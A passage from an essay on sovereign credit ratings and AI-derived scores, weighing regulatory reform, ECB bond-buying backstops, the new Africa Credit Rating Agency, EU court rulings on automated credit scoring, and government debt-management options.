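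Partnoy, who thinks official rules created most of the agencies' value, points out that Moody's shares gained about 355% between July 2010 and January 2017, while the S&P 500 share index gained 112%. The reform did not ruin Moody's, but the rise in its shares doesn't show that the remaining rules explain its profits, because interest rates were very low in those years and companies sold a great many bonds that needed ratings.

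In *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, Mollengarden thinks Congress misunderstood its own complaint. Congress objected that lenders relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance was sensible, but the law banned every reference to ratings.

Removing rules could still help governments near the line between investment grade and speculative grade. allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026) summarises a study of 35 emerging economies by Laura Jaramillo and Catalina Tejada of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The study found that reaching investment grade lowered spreads by 36% beyond what economic conditions would predict. Upgrades within investment grade lowered them by only 5% to 10%, and upgrades within speculative grade had no measurable effect. Rules that keep many funds out of speculative-grade bonds probably explain much of that difference.

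The reform could also work without changing every lender's habits. In the earlier refinancing example, a bad rating prevents repayment in a bad year once slightly more than 23% of the lending follows it. If rules tie 30% of the lending to the rating, the government therefore defaults. If the rules are removed and the lenders who provide a third of that 30% start to judge for themselves, only 20% of the lending still follows the rating, and the government can repay.

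But funds would lose a cheap safeguard. A manager who no longer has to sell a government's bonds when its rating falls to BB+ may keep lending to a government in real trouble, and savers would bear the loss. Keeping AI-derived scores out of rules now would be easier than removing them later, but regulators would then forgo a measure that might be better than the one they use.

### A central bank that promises to buy

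A backstop leaves the score in place and lowers the cost of deviating from it. The ECB's 2012 promise was open only to governments that had agreed a programme with the rescue fund. On 21 July 2022 the ECB announced a second backstop without that requirement, the Transmission Protection Instrument. The bank can use it to buy a country's bonds, with no limit set in advance, when borrowing costs rise in an "unwarranted, disorderly" way that interferes with monetary policy. Before buying, its Governing Council considers whether the government

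- complies with the EU's deficit rules, or at least has not failed to act on the EU's recommendations for correcting its deficit;
- has no severe economic imbalances that it has failed to address;
- has a sustainable debt;
- keeps its commitments under the EU's pandemic recovery fund and follows the European Commission's advice on economic policy.

The ECB bought nothing under the instrument in its first three years, although the promise alone may have held spreads down.

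Such a promise leaves a government limited freedom, as France's case shows. France has been under the EU's excessive deficit procedure since July 2024. It can still qualify for help unless the other governments find that it has failed to take effective action on its deficit. If its parliament voted down the planned savings, that could therefore both frighten lenders and endanger France's protection. The backstop is meant for governments that lenders have misjudged, and it offers little to one that wants to borrow more than the EU's rules allow.

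The worry that a central bank will use its support to shape policy also has a precedent. On 5 August 2011 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and Draghi, who was to succeed him, wrote privately to Berlusconi. They asked for a balanced budget a year earlier than planned, changes to pensions and wage bargaining, and the opening of local public services to competition. Three days later the ECB began buying Italian bonds. The letter was far more specific about policy than a bond yield can be, and Italian voters learned its contents only when a newspaper printed it in September.

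To decide that a spread of 170 basis points is "unwarranted", the ECB also needs an estimate of what the spread should be. Its economists have to produce that estimate with a model, and the result could differ by a percentage point depending on how they account for investors' mood. If they came to rely on an AI system for the estimate, a government could escape the effects of the lenders' score only with a favourable score from the ECB.

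The conditions exist to stop a government from borrowing as it likes and leaving the rest of the euro area with part of the losses. Looser conditions would give governments more discretion but weaken the discipline that many economists want.

### More scorers

African governments have chosen to add their own rating agency, the Africa Credit Rating Agency, which opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026 under a mandate from the African Union. According to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026), it is a private company that must fund itself, and governments cannot own shares in it. It is meant to complement the three large agencies, which rate only 32 African states.

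The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026) reports that Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union's commission, warned at the launch that the agency alone would not significantly reduce borrowing costs. Hanan Morsy of the UN commission estimated the continent's excess interest at about $75 billion a year. The African Union's figures show that Africa paid $163 billion in interest and principal on its external debt in 2024, of which $75 billion would be 46%. The estimate either covers much more than external debt or is too high.

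Orucho (2026) points out in *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency* that the agency's influence will depend on whether investors use its ratings. Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit* explains that rules tie many investors to the three large agencies, and that DBRS and the Japan Credit Rating Agency took many years to win international recognition.

Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn’t a good idea* (2025) predicts that the new agency will be more optimistic than its rivals and that investors will discount its ratings for that reason. It also cites IMF research showing that African governments pay more to borrow than governments elsewhere with the same ratings. The gap disappears once the research accounts for weak budget transparency, unreliable regulation and similar problems. If lenders already charge more than the ratings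 imply, a better rating from a less familiar agency will probably have little effect on what they charge. Chatham House thinks the agency would be more useful for rating local-currency debt, where borrowers do not compete with the whole world for funds.

Regulators could make new scorers matter by accepting their scores in regulation, as the ECB did with DBRS. But a rule that counts the best available score loses its meaning when scores are cheap enough to produce that there are many scorers. If a government deserves BB+ and each scorer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving it investment grade, the chance that at least one does so is 34% with four scorers and 88% with 20. Counting the middle score would avoid this, but would help less when most scorers underrate a government. Kruck adds that agencies paid by borrowers might compete by giving generous ratings.

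A public agency would not need to please its customers. The European Commission estimated in 2013 that setting one up would cost €300 million to €500 million over five years. That is €60 million to €100 million a year, about what France would pay in extra annual interest if the rate on its planned 2027 borrowing rose by two or three basis points. Cost is therefore a weak objection. A stronger one is that the agency would rate the governments that finance it. Mennillo and Sinclair reply that private agencies have made serious errors too, and that a public one could build a reputation on other borrowers before it rated any state. But if investors assume that a public agency lacks independence, its ratings will fail even if they are accurate. AI could make the agency cheaper to run but would not solve that problem.

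### A right to a human decision

European courts have gone furthest in protecting people from automated scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her only general information, said the details were a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

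The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it allows exceptions, the person can usually demand that a human review the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau, which could, would have no duty to do so.

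The court based its judgment on what lenders do in practice rather than on their formal right to decide. This makes the judgment the closest the law comes to addressing the worry about AI-derived scores. But lenders can still evade it. SCHUFA responded that most of its clients called the score important but not usually decisive, and a lender can support that claim by having an employee sign each refusal.

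In February 2025 the Court added a right to a useful explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how, for example by learning how different data would have changed the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

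The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the AI is used to detect fraud. Once the act's duties for such systems apply, the provider will have to ensure that a person can disregard or reverse the output, and the lender will have to assign someone competent to supervise the system. The act also mentions the risk of supervisors trusting the machine automatically, but it does not specify how often they should disagree with it.

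None of this covers governments, because data protection law protects living people, and France's budget is not personal data. Extending the laws to states would take more than changing a definition. A rejected borrower can ask the lender to reconsider, but a bond yield comes from thousands of trades, and no investor is obliged to lend to a government. Even if a court ordered a human review of every score, investors could still sell the government's bonds. There is even less basis for protecting a bill before parliament, which isn't an applicant at all.

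The right to an explanation could transfer more easily. European rules already give a government a day to correct factual errors before an agency publishes its rating. Lawmakers could require anyone who sells an AI-derived score of a government to disclose which facts would have changed the score. This would help a finance ministry find mistakes, but also help it game the score. A right to challenge scores in court would be riskier, because governments could use it to frighten scorers whose warnings were correct.

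### What a government can do alone

A government can limit how much lenders' opinions raise its interest bill by borrowing for longer. If it owes 100% of GDP and refinances a sixteenth each year instead of an eighth, a 1.5 percentage point rise in its yield adds 0.28% of GDP to its interest bill in the third year instead of 0.56%. But long bonds usually have higher yields, and an extra 0.3 percentage points would eventually cost 0.3% of GDP every year, including years without trouble. The better reason to pay this is that in a year when lenders were refusing, the government would have to refinance only 6.25% of GDP instead of 12.5%.

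A cash reserve is cheaper. A reserve large enough to cover six months of refinancing at the faster pace would be 6.25% of GDP. If the government pays one percentage point more on its debt than it earns on the cash, the reserve costs about 0.06% of GDP a year. It gives the government time to negotiate or wait for a panic to pass, but it isn't enough to fund a large deficit for years.

Domestic lenders may also be less likely to leave. Japan's government owes more than twice the country's annual output, yet for decades it borrowed at some of the lowest rates in the world, mostly from Japanese institutions and its own central bank. Italy raised about €18 billion in June 2023 from a bond sold only to households, who seldom trade on a change in a rating. The danger is that a government's financial troubles then spread to its citizens. In the Eurozone crisis, banks that held large amounts of their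 own government's bonds weakened along with it. A state that presses its banks and pension funds to lend to it at low rates is also, in effect, taxing savers without a vote.

Better information works differently, by changing what lenders believe. Chatham House recommends publishing reliable figures on budgets and debts, and employing staff to answer investors' questions. It cites Senegal's hidden debt of about $11 billion, a third of GDP. allAfrica's *AfDB Launches Initiative to Strengthen Africa's Sovereign Credit Rating Capacity* (2026) reports that the African Development Bank started an initiative in November 2026 to train governments in dealing with rating agencies. However, openness also exposes a government to more market discipline, since lenders will charge higher interest if it reveals bad news.

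A ministry also needs people who can tell whether a score is wrong. The US Congressional Budget Office, which makes independent forecasts for the legislature, costs about $70 million a year, a tiny fraction of the interest on American debt. Smaller countries could share such an office. To keep their skills, its economists would have to make their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, and publish both so that others could compare them with the results. Some of the economists' forecasts would be worse than the AI's, and a government could use overly optimistic ones to put off savings it needed to make.
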